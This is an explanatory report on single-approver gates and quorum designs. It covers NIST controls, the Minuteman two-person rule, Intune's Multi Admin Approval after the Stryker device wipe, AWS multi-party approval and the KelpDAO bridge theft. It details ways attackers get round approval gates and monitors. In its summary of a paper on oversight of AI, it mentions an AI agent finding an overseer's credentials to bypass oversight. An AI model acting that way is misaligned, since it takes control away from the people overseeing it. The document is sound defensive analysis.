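# Single-approver gates in automated systems: the insider and stolen-credential risk, and the quorum designs meant to close it

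## Approval gates, insiders and separation of duties

Many automated systems run mostly without human involvement and stop only before an action that would be hard or impossible to undo. Payment software may hold a large transfer, a device-management console a command to erase laptops, and a backup service a request to delete old copies. An approval gate is a point where the system holds an action until an authorized party approves it. If one person, account or verifier can open the gate alone, it is a single-approver gate. The idea is about as old as shared computers. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that users must satisfy before they get access, so that someone has to consider whether they need it.

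Requiring a single approver takes little time or effort and will catch many honest mistakes, but whoever controls the approver controls the action. The approver may be an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who misuses it by choice, under pressure or because they were deceived. An outsider may also obtain the approver's password, session or key (credential compromise), and the system then cannot tell the outsider's use from the approver's own. The usual remedy is a quorum, a rule that an action proceeds only if at least k of n listed approvers approve it. The smallest quorum is dual authorization, in which two authorized parties must approve the same action.

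### One deletion, step by step

Deleting a company's backups is serious enough to have its own entry in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog of safeguards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose a company copies its databases every night and keeps each copy for a year. A storage engineer proposes deleting expired copies, an operations manager approves the deletion, and a program removes the files. Backups matter most when the live data disappears, so anyone who wants to ruin or extort the company has good reason to target the backups first.

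The engineer first files a request that lists the copies and gives a reason. A dishonest engineer can slip last week's copies into a list of expired ones, or file the request on the evening before a holiday, when the manager will want to deal with it quickly. A thief with the engineer's password can do the same, and can imitate the wording of earlier requests. Neither can delete anything through the gate yet, unless the engineer's account can also approve requests, in which case the gate is little more than a confirmation step.

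Next the software shows the manager a summary, perhaps a name, a date range and a size. The manager judges this summary, but the program acts on the underlying file identifiers, which may not match it. Someone who can edit the labels on the copies, or who has planted malware on the manager's laptop, can make current copies look like expired ones. The result is blind approval, in which even an honest manager approves without a reliable view of what the program will execute.

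When a manager approves a request, the system checks that the session belongs to the manager's account and that the account is on the list of approvers. It doesn't check the manager's reasons, so a manager who wants the backups gone can approve a request they know to be false. A thief in the manager's session can approve it too. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", under which access is refused unless there is a positive reason to grant it. A gate that opens by itself after a day without an answer breaks that principle, because an attacker then needs only to keep the manager busy.

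People bypass a gate at the execution step. If the engineer also has an administrator's account on the storage service, they can delete the files there without filing a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" addresses this by requiring the system to check every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. A time lock, an enforced delay between approval and execution, can also help if someone other than the approver watches the queue and can cancel.

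A less obvious way around the gate is to change the list of approvers. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can reach a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access rules, can change the rules about who may change them, and so on upwards. An administrator who can add an approver, or switch the gate off for an hour, has the same power as the operations manager. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, in the same NIST catalog, addresses this with an optional requirement that two qualified people approve and implement any change to the components the organization has listed.

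Finally, the system records who proposed the deletion, who approved it and when. This record is of limited use after a deletion because it cannot restore the files. If the credentials were stolen, it will also name the wrong person, and an insider with rights over the log can remove the entry. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording could replace prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the stored traces of tampering. Requiring approval for changes to the log partly addresses this problem. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces an earlier edition of a NIST control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

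### Four ways a sole approver fails

The operations manager might approve the false request out of malice, even with no outside party involved. For example, a manager who is leaving with a grievance might approve it to hurt the company.

A manager with no wish to misuse the gate may still give in to bribery or coercion. Both have the same effect on the gate, but they call for different remedies, because a threatened manager may welcome a discreet way to raise the alarm, while a bribed one will not use it. Under deception, the manager means well but approves the wrong thing because of a false label, a forged ticket or a phone call from a supposed superior. In a credential compromise, somebody else acts under the manager's name without the manager doing anything.

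A stronger login, such as one that requires a code from a phone or a hardware key, solves little of the problem of misused accounts because it improves only authentication. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access. In cases of malice, bribery, coercion and deception, the person at the keyboard really is the manager, so even a perfect identity check would correctly let them through.

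A stronger login helps against stolen credentials, often a good deal, because a thief with a phished password can't log in without the hardware key. But the login verifies identity before the approval happens, so malicious software on the manager's laptop can wait for the manager to log in and then use the open session. The help desk that replaces lost hardware keys is another weak point, because a caller can deceive the person who approves the replacement. NIST discusses misuse by authorized users together with misuse by outsiders using compromised accounts, and for both it prescribes logging and analyzing the use of privileged functions. That is sensible, since the two look alike from inside the system, but it detects misuse only after the approver's account has acted.

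### A threat model of human oversight

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the people who supervise AI systems. Five of its seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and most research on the subject has concerned whether overseers can do the job effectively. Ditz and colleagues considered what an attacker could gain by targeting the overseers.

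They applied threat modeling, a standard security procedure, to oversight as if it were a computer application. The analyst diagrams who sends what to whom, lists what needs protection, goes through a catalog of attack types and proposes countermeasures. Their diagram has five privilege boundaries, where rights, including the right to intervene, change between one party and another. Two separate the users from the AI system and from the oversight staff. A third separates the AI system from the oversight staff, who need higher rights than the system to stop or correct it. An approval gate would sit at this boundary. The last two separate the staff from their superiors and from an external advisory board, which issues guidelines but has no rights inside the system.

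Ditz and colleagues list the oversight staff's credentials among the assets to protect, because a login with such high privileges is an obvious target. They also list four conditions for effective oversight that earlier research had identified. Overseers need to understand the AI system ("epistemic access"), be able to intervene in it ("causal power"), have control over their own actions ("self-control"), and want to do the job for the right reasons ("fitting intentions").

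The threats to the last two conditions closely match the operations manager's failures. Bribery undermines fitting intentions, and an overseer who took the job to sabotage it never had them. Coercion undermines self-control, since an outsider now decides what the overseer does. Ditz and colleagues also count stolen credentials as an attack on self-control, because the system registers the thief's actions as the overseer's. This makes more sense if the aim is to protect the account's behavior, since the victim of a theft still controls their own actions. Deception about the action itself fits best under epistemic access, although Ditz and colleagues mostly discuss social engineering as a way to steal logins. They add that an AI agent with access to poorly secured tools might find an overseer's credentials and use them to bypass oversight completely.

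The paper proposes six countermeasures:

- intrusion detection
- encryption
- network management, against attacks that flood a service with traffic
- transparency about software components and training data
- training for oversight staff
- red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its flaws

Of the six measures, training is the main answer to bribery and coercion. It covers simulated phishing, procedures for reporting threats, secure whistleblowing channels and rules on conflicts of interest. Training may well make an overseer less likely to fail, but it does not limit the consequences when one does. None of the six measures adds a second approver, so a well-trained overseer who is threatened and cannot report it in time can still open the gate alone.

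Ditz and colleagues give a worked example of an AI system that reads retinal scans in an eye clinic. The doctors both use the system for diagnosis and oversee it, so conscientious oversight may require them to expose their own medical errors. Ditz and colleagues recommend a layered structure that distributes power between different parties, but they do not specify how many of those parties must agree, or on what.

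Ditz and colleagues analyzed threats to oversight systems but ran no experiments, such as attacking a working system. They did not estimate how likely or damaging each threat is, leaving that to people who model a specific installation. They present their countermeasures as a minimal set. The paper therefore gives good reason to count the approver as a target, but much weaker reason to choose one protection over another.

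### Separation of duties and quorums

Separation of duties and quorums are two remedies for the single approver, and they stop different attacks. Separation of duties assigns the steps of a task, such as proposing, approving, executing and auditing, to different parties. A quorum requires several parties to share one step, approval. The two are easy to confuse, probably because both put more people between a request and its execution.

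Suppose the company separates duties strictly. The engineer can only propose, the manager can only approve, a third employee runs the storage service and a fourth reviews the logs. Although four people take part, the manager is still a single approver. If the engineer files a false request, only the manager can stop it before the backups are deleted, because the reviewer finds out afterwards. Now suppose the company drops this separation and requires any two of five administrators to approve a deletion, while each of the five can also run the storage service and edit the logs. One bribed administrator can no longer get a deletion approved alone, but can delete the files directly on the storage service and then edit the logs to hide it.

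A form signed by a proposer and an approver shows that two people handled the action, but perhaps only one of them reviewed it, so the number of signatures is not enough to tell which arrangement a company has. If the system counts the proposal as the first of two approvals, a dishonest proposer needs only one other person to fail to stop the action.

The early literature did not fully distinguish separation of duties from quorums. Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles and credited the observation to R. Needham in 1973. They argued that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. Their first example, a bank's safe-deposit box with one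 key for the customer and one for the bank, is closer to separation of duties because the keyholders have different roles. Their second, a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command, is a plain quorum. They also imagined a user who wants a file to change only when two users agree, and noted that standard systems of the time could not express such a rule without special programming.

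Their argument depends on the keys being independent. Another of the eight principles, "least common mechanism", is to minimize the mechanisms that many users share and depend on. Two approvers who log in through the same identity service share such a mechanism, and one attack on it can defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) is about the integrity of business data, where a false entry in the accounts may do more damage than a leaked secret. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified programs, and the system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data. Only the person who certifies a program may change the list of its users, and that person may not run it. Every program must also log enough for someone to reconstruct what it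 did.

If the model were applied to the backups, the employee who certifies the deletion program and decides who may run it could not run it themselves. This is a fairly pure form of separation of duties, and it partly answers the question about O'Hara, because being able to change the list no longer allows someone to delete the backups themselves. The certifier could still put an accomplice on the list, and nothing in the model's nine rules by itself requires two people to agree on a particular deletion.

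NIST covers separation of duties and quorum approval in separate entries. In AC-5, on separation of duties, it directs organizations to identify and document which duties need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The stated purpose is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", and NIST adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. In AC-3(2), on quorum approval, NIST directs organizations to "enforce dual authorization" for privileged commands or other actions that they select. Such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute".

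That wording is still current. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog that August, focusing on software updates and patches. The list of changes on the forum of ISC2, an association of security professionals, does not include AC-3, AC-5 or the backup control CP-9.

NIST sets a higher standard for deleting backups. Under CP-9(7), deletion "cannot occur unless two qualified individuals carry out the task", and both should have the expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organization's policies. AC-3(2) requires only that the two people be authorized. The expertise matters because a second approver who cannot interpret the request is likely to approve whatever the first one did. For both controls, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

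In its discussion of AC-3(2), NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of waiting for two people when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Another control, AC-3(10), allows an audited override of access controls in defined circumstances, such as a threat to human life. If one person can use this override alone, the company has a single-approver gate again.

### The Minuteman launch crew

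The US Air Force uses a physical form of dual authorization for its Minuteman nuclear missiles, a two-person rule meant to stop one person from launching a missile by accident or out of malice. When a launch order arrives, both officers in the crew compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. If they agree that the order is valid, each officer inserts a launch key into the control panel, and they turn the keys at the same time. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch control center must also verify the order and turn its own keys, so a launch takes four keys.

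Comparing the codes addresses the same problem that the backup manager has with the on-screen summary, because the officers check the order against something a forger could not have altered. The distance between the key slots addresses a problem that is harder to solve in software. Approvals from two accounts may come from one person who has both passwords, but two keys that must turn together and are too far apart for one person to reach require two people in the room. Air Force policy on critical weapons adds that each person must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure by the other, which is close to NIST's requirement for "qualified" individuals.

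These precautions protect against a rogue officer or a forged order, but not against a genuine order that nobody should have given. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum pointed out in 2011 that the procedure authenticates the order and the officers but does not check the sanity of the person who issued the order. The two-person rule applies in missile silos and on submarines, but the US president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

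## The Stryker device wipe and second-administrator approval

On 11 March 2026 an attacker wiped computers at Stryker, a US medical technology company, using the company's own management software, Microsoft Intune. Intune lets administrators install programs on employees' devices, change their settings and erase them remotely, as they routinely do when someone loses a laptop. By default, one administrator can order a wipe alone, but an optional setting called Multi Admin Approval holds the order until another administrator approves it. Some security specialists have since argued that this setting would have stopped the attack, and others that an attacker with enough access could have supplied the second approval too.

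### The attack

In a letter of 16 March, Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, wrote that the attacker had wiped internal virtual infrastructure through Intune, leaving laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable (Stryker, 2026). He added that the attack affected only the company's internal Microsoft environment and that all Stryker products remained safe to use. But electronic ordering was down, and sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Cyber Daily's *Surgeries delayed as a result of Stryker cyber attack* (2026) reports Stryker's announcement that some surgeries had been delayed.

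The letter also states that the attacker deployed no malware. Stryker qualified this a week later, in the 23 March entry of its *Customer Updates* (2026), describing it as what the company had believed early in the investigation, before further work with outside experts, including Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. The wipe command itself needed no malware, since erasing devices is one of Intune's normal functions.

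Handala, a pro-Iranian hacking group, claimed the attack the same day. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) noted that neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed Iranian involvement. SANS (2026), a security training organization, reported that by 19 March the FBI had seized two websites that a threat group used. In its customer updates that day, Stryker thanked the government for seizing domains linked to the "purported threat actors".

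On 18 March the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued an alert about the attack, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. The alert, Stryker's letter and the security guidance Microsoft published after the attack do not include a count of wiped devices. Patch My PC, which sells software for keeping devices up to date, cited reports of around 80,000 devices and claims by the attackers of up to 200,000, and warned against accepting every number as fact. Attackers who publicize their work have a reason to exaggerate, so the higher figure needs independent confirmation.

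Whether a second approval would have helped depends heavily on which accounts the attackers controlled, which is also unclear. Patch My PC cited reports that they had compromised an Intune administrator's account, but Stryker's letter did not explain how they got in, and CISA referred only to the misuse of legitimate management software. In *Hardening Intune*, the consultant Perez (2026) described a common pattern in which the attacker takes over an Intune administrator's account, creates a new Global Administrator and then wipes the devices. A Global Administrator has the highest level of access to a company's Microsoft services and can create other accounts. Perez did not name Stryker, so his description makes it plausible that the March attackers created one but does not establish it.

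### How Multi Admin Approval works

Three days after the attack, Microsoft (2026) published *Best practices for securing Microsoft Intune*, which advised companies to give administrators only the permissions their jobs require, use phishing-resistant logins, and turn on Multi Admin Approval for sensitive changes. CISA made the same three recommendations in its alert and said the principles also apply to other device-management software. For high-impact actions such as wiping devices, CISA recommended requiring "a second administrative account's approval". Intune checks that two accounts are involved, not that two people are.

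A company turns the feature on by creating access policies. Each policy names one type of change to protect and a group of people who can approve it. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists the types:

- wiping, retiring or deleting a device
- deploying apps
- deploying scripts to Windows devices
- compliance policies and configuration policies
- administrators' roles within Intune
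- device categories
- the access policies themselves

When a policy requires approval for a wipe, the administrator who orders it must enter a business justification, and Intune places the request in a queue. An approver reviews the request and approves or rejects it. After approval, the administrator who made the request must return and select "Complete" before Intune carries out the wipe. The request expires if nobody processes it within three days. Microsoft gave a limit of 30 days in an earlier version of the documentation, which left old requests open to careless approval for much longer.

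Approvers must belong to the group named in the policy and have permission to read the type of item they are approving. The group must also have a role in Intune. Administrators cannot approve their own requests, even if they belong to the approver group, and Global Administrators also need someone else's approval. An attacker who controls only one administrator's account therefore cannot use it to both request and approve a wipe.

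This is dual authorization in which the requester counts as one of the two parties. One approval is enough, however many people are in the approver group. A larger group makes it easier to find an approver in an urgent case, but gives an attacker more people to deceive and more accounts to steal. Perez suggests two or three senior administrators who do not run Intune day to day. An attacker who has compromised the Intune team is then less likely to already have an approver's account, although the approvers still need to know enough about the work to spot an unusual request.

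Intune does not notify approvers about new requests, and Microsoft tells administrators with an urgent change to contact the approvers themselves. An attacker's request may therefore sit in the queue unnoticed. It will not run without approval, so the devices remain safe, but the company misses an early warning that someone has taken over an administrator's account.

### Would it have stopped the wipe?

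Perez (2026) argued in *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* that, in most of these attacks, second-administrator approval would have made a wipe request from a compromised account wait for a second person, giving the company time to respond. He added that most of the companies he assesses have not enabled the feature. Reinhard (2026) wrote in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* that requiring approval for device wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack.

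This is probably right if the attackers had only an Intune administrator's account and the company had protected the other ways to do the same damage. Reinhard warned that an attacker who cannot wipe devices may retire them or send them a malicious script instead. Scripts are a particular concern because Intune can run them with full system rights on every enrolled Windows computer. Perez cited research by the security company Mandiant in which control of these scripts led to Global Administrator access. A policy that covers wipes but not scripts could therefore let an attacker gain enough access to defeat the wipe policy.

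Even if Stryker had required approval for every type of change on the day of the attack, another route around the gate would have remained open. In March, Multi Admin Approval applied to people who signed in, but not to programs that used their own credentials to send commands through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's services. An attacker who had stolen the credentials of a program with sufficient permissions could have wiped devices without approval. Reinhard raised this problem in April, and Microsoft fixed it in June, according to *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026).

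Under the current rules, a program must include a justification with its request. Intune returns an error and a code, and the program sends the request again with that code once a person has approved it. Microsoft does not allow programs to approve requests. This prevents an attacker from using one compromised program to approve another's command, but unattended software must wait for a person.

Companies can exempt trusted programs from approval, but a second administrator must approve each exemption before it takes effect. Patch My PC tested the change with a script that uploaded an app to Intune. The upload succeeded, but Intune blocked the final update until the testers added an exemption. Patch My PC's own product depends on such exemptions, and the company reasonably argues that waiting for approval of every security update would leave devices exposed. Still, Reinhard is right that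 each exempt program is a way around the gate. If an attacker steals the credentials of an exempt program that can deploy apps to the whole company, the second administrator has already approved the exemption, and nobody has to approve what the attacker deploys.

Patch My PC also found an option to exempt individual users from approval, even when they sign in normally. Microsoft's page on automated calls describes exemptions only for programs and states that administrators who sign in still need approval. Companies should check their own settings for exempt users, because an exempt administrator can wipe devices alone.

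The strongest criticism, made by McMurry (2026) in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, is that an attacker with Global Administrator access could create another account, make it an approver and approve the wipe within minutes. Reinhard, despite his claim about Stryker, also concluded that the feature gives "zero protection against a compromised Global Admin account". His two claims are compatible only if the Stryker attackers lacked that access or could not have obtained it with the gate in place. If they created a new Global Administrator, as in the pattern Perez described, Multi Admin Approval alone would probably have delayed them only briefly.

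### Protecting the policy and the list of approvers

Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara applies to both the access policy and the membership of the approver group, because an attacker might change either. Microsoft allows Intune Administrators, and anyone with a suitable custom role, to create, edit and delete access policies, but it lists the policies among the items that approval protects. To create one, an administrator submits it, someone with a separate account approves it, and the first administrator returns to complete it. Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval*, a guide by another software vendor, confirms that edits also need another administrator's approval. This prevents a single account from editing a policy to replace its approver group or add an exemption.

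It is less clear whether deleting the policy itself requires a second administrator. A policy that protects Intune roles can lock a company out if someone enables it before the approver group has its own role, because assigning that role would then require an approval that nobody can give. Microsoft's solution is to delete the policy, wait three to five minutes, correct the roles and create the policy again. Microsoft lists deletion among the actions that need approval on protected items, but these instructions include no approval step. If one administrator can delete the policy alone, an attacker who controls one administrator's account can remove the gate the same way. A company can check by trying the deletion from a single account in a test environment.

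Access policies belong to Intune, but the approver group is a security group in Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages a company's accounts and logins. The policy on roles covers which groups have roles in Intune, but Microsoft does not list adding a person to an existing group among the protected changes. An attacker who can edit the approver group could therefore add an accomplice's account without changing the access policy. The attacker would then control both accounts and could use one to approve the other's requests, which would satisfy the rule that the requester and approver must differ.

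To make this harder, Reinhard recommends that companies use a role-assignable group, a type of Entra group whose membership fewer administrators can change. This helps against an attacker with an Intune administrator's account, but not against one with a Global Administrator's account. The approval gate for device wipes therefore depends on a separate gate for Global Administrator accounts, which can appoint its approvers.

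Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management can provide one. Administrators activate powerful roles for a limited time when they need them, rather than holding them permanently. Perez recommends a limit of one hour for Global Administrators, with approval from a small group of senior staff, and four hours for Intune Administrators, without approval. McMurry would also require a hardware key for each activation, so that a stolen open session would not be enough to activate a role.

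These measures help before an attacker becomes a Global Administrator. After that, McMurry notes, the attacker can change the login rules that protect the approval process. Companies therefore also need protection that takes effect during a wipe. McMurry proposes that five wipes in 15 minutes should automatically end the sessions of the administrator and of anyone who has recently activated a powerful role. A few devices would be lost, but this would protect the rest, even if the attacker controlled the second approver.

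The cut-off would also interrupt legitimate bulk wipes, and it would help less if Intune had already accepted a large batch of commands before the sessions ended. McMurry claims that, of the two controls, only the cut-off would have made a difference at Stryker. He bases this on the outcome and on assumptions about the attackers' access, and he treats the attackers' figure of 200,000 devices as fact. The argument for a cut-off is sound without those assumptions, because a cut-off limits the damage however the attacker obtained approval.

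WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap* describes a related feature in Workspace ONE, a competitor to Intune, that limits how many devices an administrator can wipe in a set period. Once wipes reach the limit, the software holds the remaining commands until an administrator unlocks them. This helps against an accidental bulk wipe, but it helps against a stolen account only if that account can't unlock the queue.

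### Multi-party approval at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar feature called multi-party approval, which companies can use with a logically air-gapped vault, a protected store for backups. AWS requires each team to have at least three approvers and each action to receive at least two approvals. It recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members so that work can continue when someone is away. If the requester is not on the team, an attacker with the requester's account therefore needs at least two approvals, whereas in Intune one is enough.

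The team becomes active only after every approver signs in and accepts an invitation. It can have up to 20 members, and a single refusal leaves it inactive, according to AWS. This is slow, but it gives the company some assurance, before an emergency, that the listed approvers exist and can reach the system.

AWS treats an approver's silence as a rejection, and requests expire after 24 hours. If the team approves a request in time, AWS runs the operation automatically with the requester's permissions, whereas Intune requires the requester to return and complete it. Running it automatically saves a step but removes a last chance for an honest requester to notice a mistake.

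AWS also requires the approval team to approve changes to its members or to the number of approvals it needs, as well as its own deletion, according to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*. An attacker with an administrator's account therefore cannot simply add two accomplices and outvote the existing members. Intune protects its access policies for a similar purpose, but that protection does not clearly extend to changes in the approver group's membership.

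The approvers sign in through AWS IAM Identity Center, a login service that a company connects to multi-party approval as an "identity source". The company can keep the approvers' logins separate from its everyday administration accounts. If the same administrators control both, the login service is a source of common-cause failure, because an attacker who takes it over might reset several approvers' credentials and vote in their names without changing the team list.

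AWS's *Multi-party approval User Guide* includes procedures for disabling the feature and deleting the identity source. A company relying on the quorum should check whether one administrator can do either alone, because protecting every change to the approval team is of limited value if someone can turn off the approval process.

### Emergency overrides

Companies sometimes need to act before a second person can respond. If a thief takes a laptop with patient records at night, the security team may want to erase it immediately, and a long wait for an approver could cause harm. The approval system can also fail, as in the role lockout that Microsoft describes. After a mass wipe, the approvers may be unable to sign in because the attacker has erased their computers too.

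Microsoft advises companies to document an emergency path and review any changes made through it. It also recommends deciding in advance who can approve requests, how quickly they should respond and what happens during an incident. These decisions reduce the need for the emergency path, since in many apparent emergencies people only need to know which approver is on call.

In Intune, an emergency account can restore access, but even an emergency Global Administrator needs another administrator to approve a protected change. To keep dual authorization when the usual administrators are unavailable, a company could prepare two emergency accounts for different people, with one account in the approver group. If one person held both sets of credentials, they could request and approve a change alone.

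Perez recommends keeping emergency credentials in a sealed envelope in a safe, rather than in a password manager on a device that Intune controls. He also suggests keeping at least one secure administrative computer outside Intune, so that an attacker cannot erase it with the others. Companies should test the recovery procedure at least once a year, or they may discover during an attack that a password has changed or that the person with the key to the safe has left.

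Perez says that emergency accounts must use phishing-resistant login methods, with the hardware keys stored in a safe, but he also exempts these accounts from the rule that would enforce such methods. The exemption prevents a faulty login rule from locking everyone out, but it also means that the company must find another way to block weaker logins to these accounts. Microsoft recommends reducing or eliminating such exemptions, so a company that keeps one should restrict the account and watch it closely.

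The override can also be much narrower than the administrator's usual powers. Intune lets companies limit an account to particular devices, such as those in one region. An emergency account for stolen laptops does not need access to every computer in the company or permission to change administrators' roles. A limit on the number of wipes would reduce the damage further, although the access policies Microsoft describes have no such limit.

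Reviewing an override afterwards works best when the change can be reversed. A reviewer can remove a wrongly assigned role the next morning, but if an administrator has wiped thousands of devices, the reviewer can only begin the recovery. For destructive actions, several people should receive an alert as soon as someone uses the emergency account, and at least one of them should be able to suspend it. Afterwards, someone other than the person who used the account should check the log against the stated emergency, replace the credentials and put the new ones in the safe.

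## The KelpDAO theft and the arithmetic of quorums

The approver at a gate can also be an automated service. On 18 April 2026, thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from a bridge between two blockchains. The bridge released the tokens because a single verifier had approved a forged message. The thieves got that approval by giving the verifier false data, without stealing its signing keys or bribing anyone to use them. Whether a second verifier would have stopped them depends on what it would have shared with the first, such as data sources.

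### How the bridge released the money

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. One blockchain cannot read another, so people move tokens between them with a bridge, which typically locks the token on one chain and issues a copy on the other. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of 72 bridge hacks, points out that the receiving chain has to trust someone to report what happened on the sending chain.

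On bridges that use LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains, services called verifiers approve transfers. Each verifier watches the sending chain, decides whether a message about a transfer is genuine, and signs it if so. A smart contract, a program that runs on the receiving chain, checks the signatures and releases the tokens if there are enough. The bridge is therefore an approval gate with verifiers as its approvers. Each application built on LayerZero chooses its own verifiers. It can list required verifiers, all of which must approve, and optional ones, of which a set number must approve.

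KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token representing a claim on cryptocurrency that its users have deposited. Its bridge held rsETH in escrow on the Ethereum blockchain and released it when a message reported that someone had locked the same amount on another chain. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) puts the reserves in escrow at $1.07 billion. The bridge's settings listed one required verifier and no optional ones, which made it a 1-of-1 gate. LayerZero Labs ran that verifier.

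According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attack took six weeks. On 6 March the attackers tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into installing malware, which gave them the keys to the developer's login sessions. The company required a second login factor everywhere, but an open session has already passed that check. The attackers used the sessions to reach the servers from which the verifier read other blockchains. They altered two of these servers to return false data to the verifier and correct data to the company's monitoring tools.

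The verifier also read from outside servers that the attackers had not altered, so the attackers flooded those servers with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier then fell back on the two altered servers and signed a message reporting a deposit that nobody had made on the Unichain blockchain. The bridge paid out 116,500 rsETH, about 18% of the supply according to Batycka's *Kelp DAO blames LayerZero defaults for $290m rsETH bridge disaster*. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security companies that LayerZero hired, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

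The theft was a case of blind approval. LayerZero found no evidence that anyone had taken the signing keys, and the smart contract correctly confirmed that the signature came from the right verifier. Verifiers also wait for the sending chain to confirm a transaction, in case the chain later reverses it, but waiting didn't help here because the attackers had invented both the deposit and its confirmation.

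OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, reports that the thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed $190 million against it. KelpDAO detected the theft and blocked further activity within the hour. This was too late to stop the first transfer, which took a single transaction, but it may have prevented others. KelpDAO claims that the verifier signed two more forged transfers, together worth over $100 million, before KelpDAO's pause blocked them, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*.

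### The dispute over the 1-of-1 setting

LayerZero and KelpDAO agree that the bridge relied on one verifier but disagree about who was responsible. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, says that the company had always recommended using several verifiers, that it and others had told KelpDAO so, and that KelpDAO chose a 1-of-1 setting anyway. In its full report a month later, LayerZero added that KelpDAO had previously required two verifiers and then reduced the number to one.

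KelpDAO replied on 20 April that it had followed the default in LayerZero's documentation. It also said the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never used it to recommend a specific change, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. In May KelpDAO published screenshots of messages in which, it said, a member of LayerZero's team approved the setting. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup* reports that KelpDAO also claimed the setting came up in eight meetings over about two and a half years and that LayerZero never flagged it as a serious risk.

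In September, Evercrest Technologies, the company behind KelpDAO, sued LayerZero and its co-founder Bryan Pellegrino in British Columbia for negligence, negligent misrepresentation and defamation. According to The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero, claims it endorsed setup* (2026), Evercrest alleges that LayerZero wrote on 2 February 2024 that there was "no problem" with the default setting, and in a 21 March message directed Evercrest to use the same 1-of-1 setting as another bridge. Evercrest also alleges that LayerZero had warned another developer, USDT0, about the risks of the default settings. Pellegrino called the claim "meritless".

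The evidence on whether 1-of-1 was the default is mixed. KelpDAO cited public data showing that about 47% of some 2,665 active LayerZero applications used one verifier and another 45% used two. The 1-of-1 setting was common, but many developers may have chosen it themselves. LayerZero replied that almost all its routes had several verifiers by default. It said that any template with only one verifier used a placeholder, so that developers would have to choose their own verifiers before going live. OpenZeppelin, which is not a party to the dispute, found that LayerZero's best-practice documentation recommended several verifiers, but its default reference materials included setups with one.

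The two accounts could both be true if KelpDAO started with two verifiers and LayerZero approved a reduction to one when KelpDAO expanded to more blockchains. LayerZero's report gives no date for the reduction, and Unchained notes that Banteg, a researcher who studied the blockchain records, could not prove which setting KelpDAO originally used.

Whatever the messages turn out to show, KelpDAO could have closed this gap by requiring a second verifier, or LayerZero could have done so by refusing to be the only one. On 8 May LayerZero (2026) apologized, writing that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions and that it had not policed what the verifier was securing. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that the company had previously resisted this point.

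Ahmadvand and colleagues add that the setting was public on the blockchain before the theft, so KelpDAO's users could have checked it. Attackers could read it too, and could also see that an account with a single key controlled KelpDAO's verifier settings. As with Intune's access policies, the problem is who may change the rule.

### What the two companies changed

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that lists it as the only required verifier. An application can still rely on a single verifier run by another company, because the smart contracts enforce whatever settings the application chooses. *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026) scheduled a change to LayerZero's default settings for 9 July, after which at least three verifiers would have to approve every message, though applications that had fixed their own settings would keep them.

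A group of key holders at LayerZero controls these defaults. In May any three of the five could change them, and the company planned to raise the threshold to five of seven in June and seven of ten by the end of the summer. An application that uses the defaults relies on this group as well as on its verifiers, so LayerZero advises applications to set their own. It also suggests that they run their own verifier and make it required, so that they can veto any transfer.

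LayerZero also replaced the cloud systems that the attackers had reached. Its verifier now needs agreement among several independent data sources that span different suppliers, hosting environments and locations. More than one person must review any change that would expand an account's permissions.

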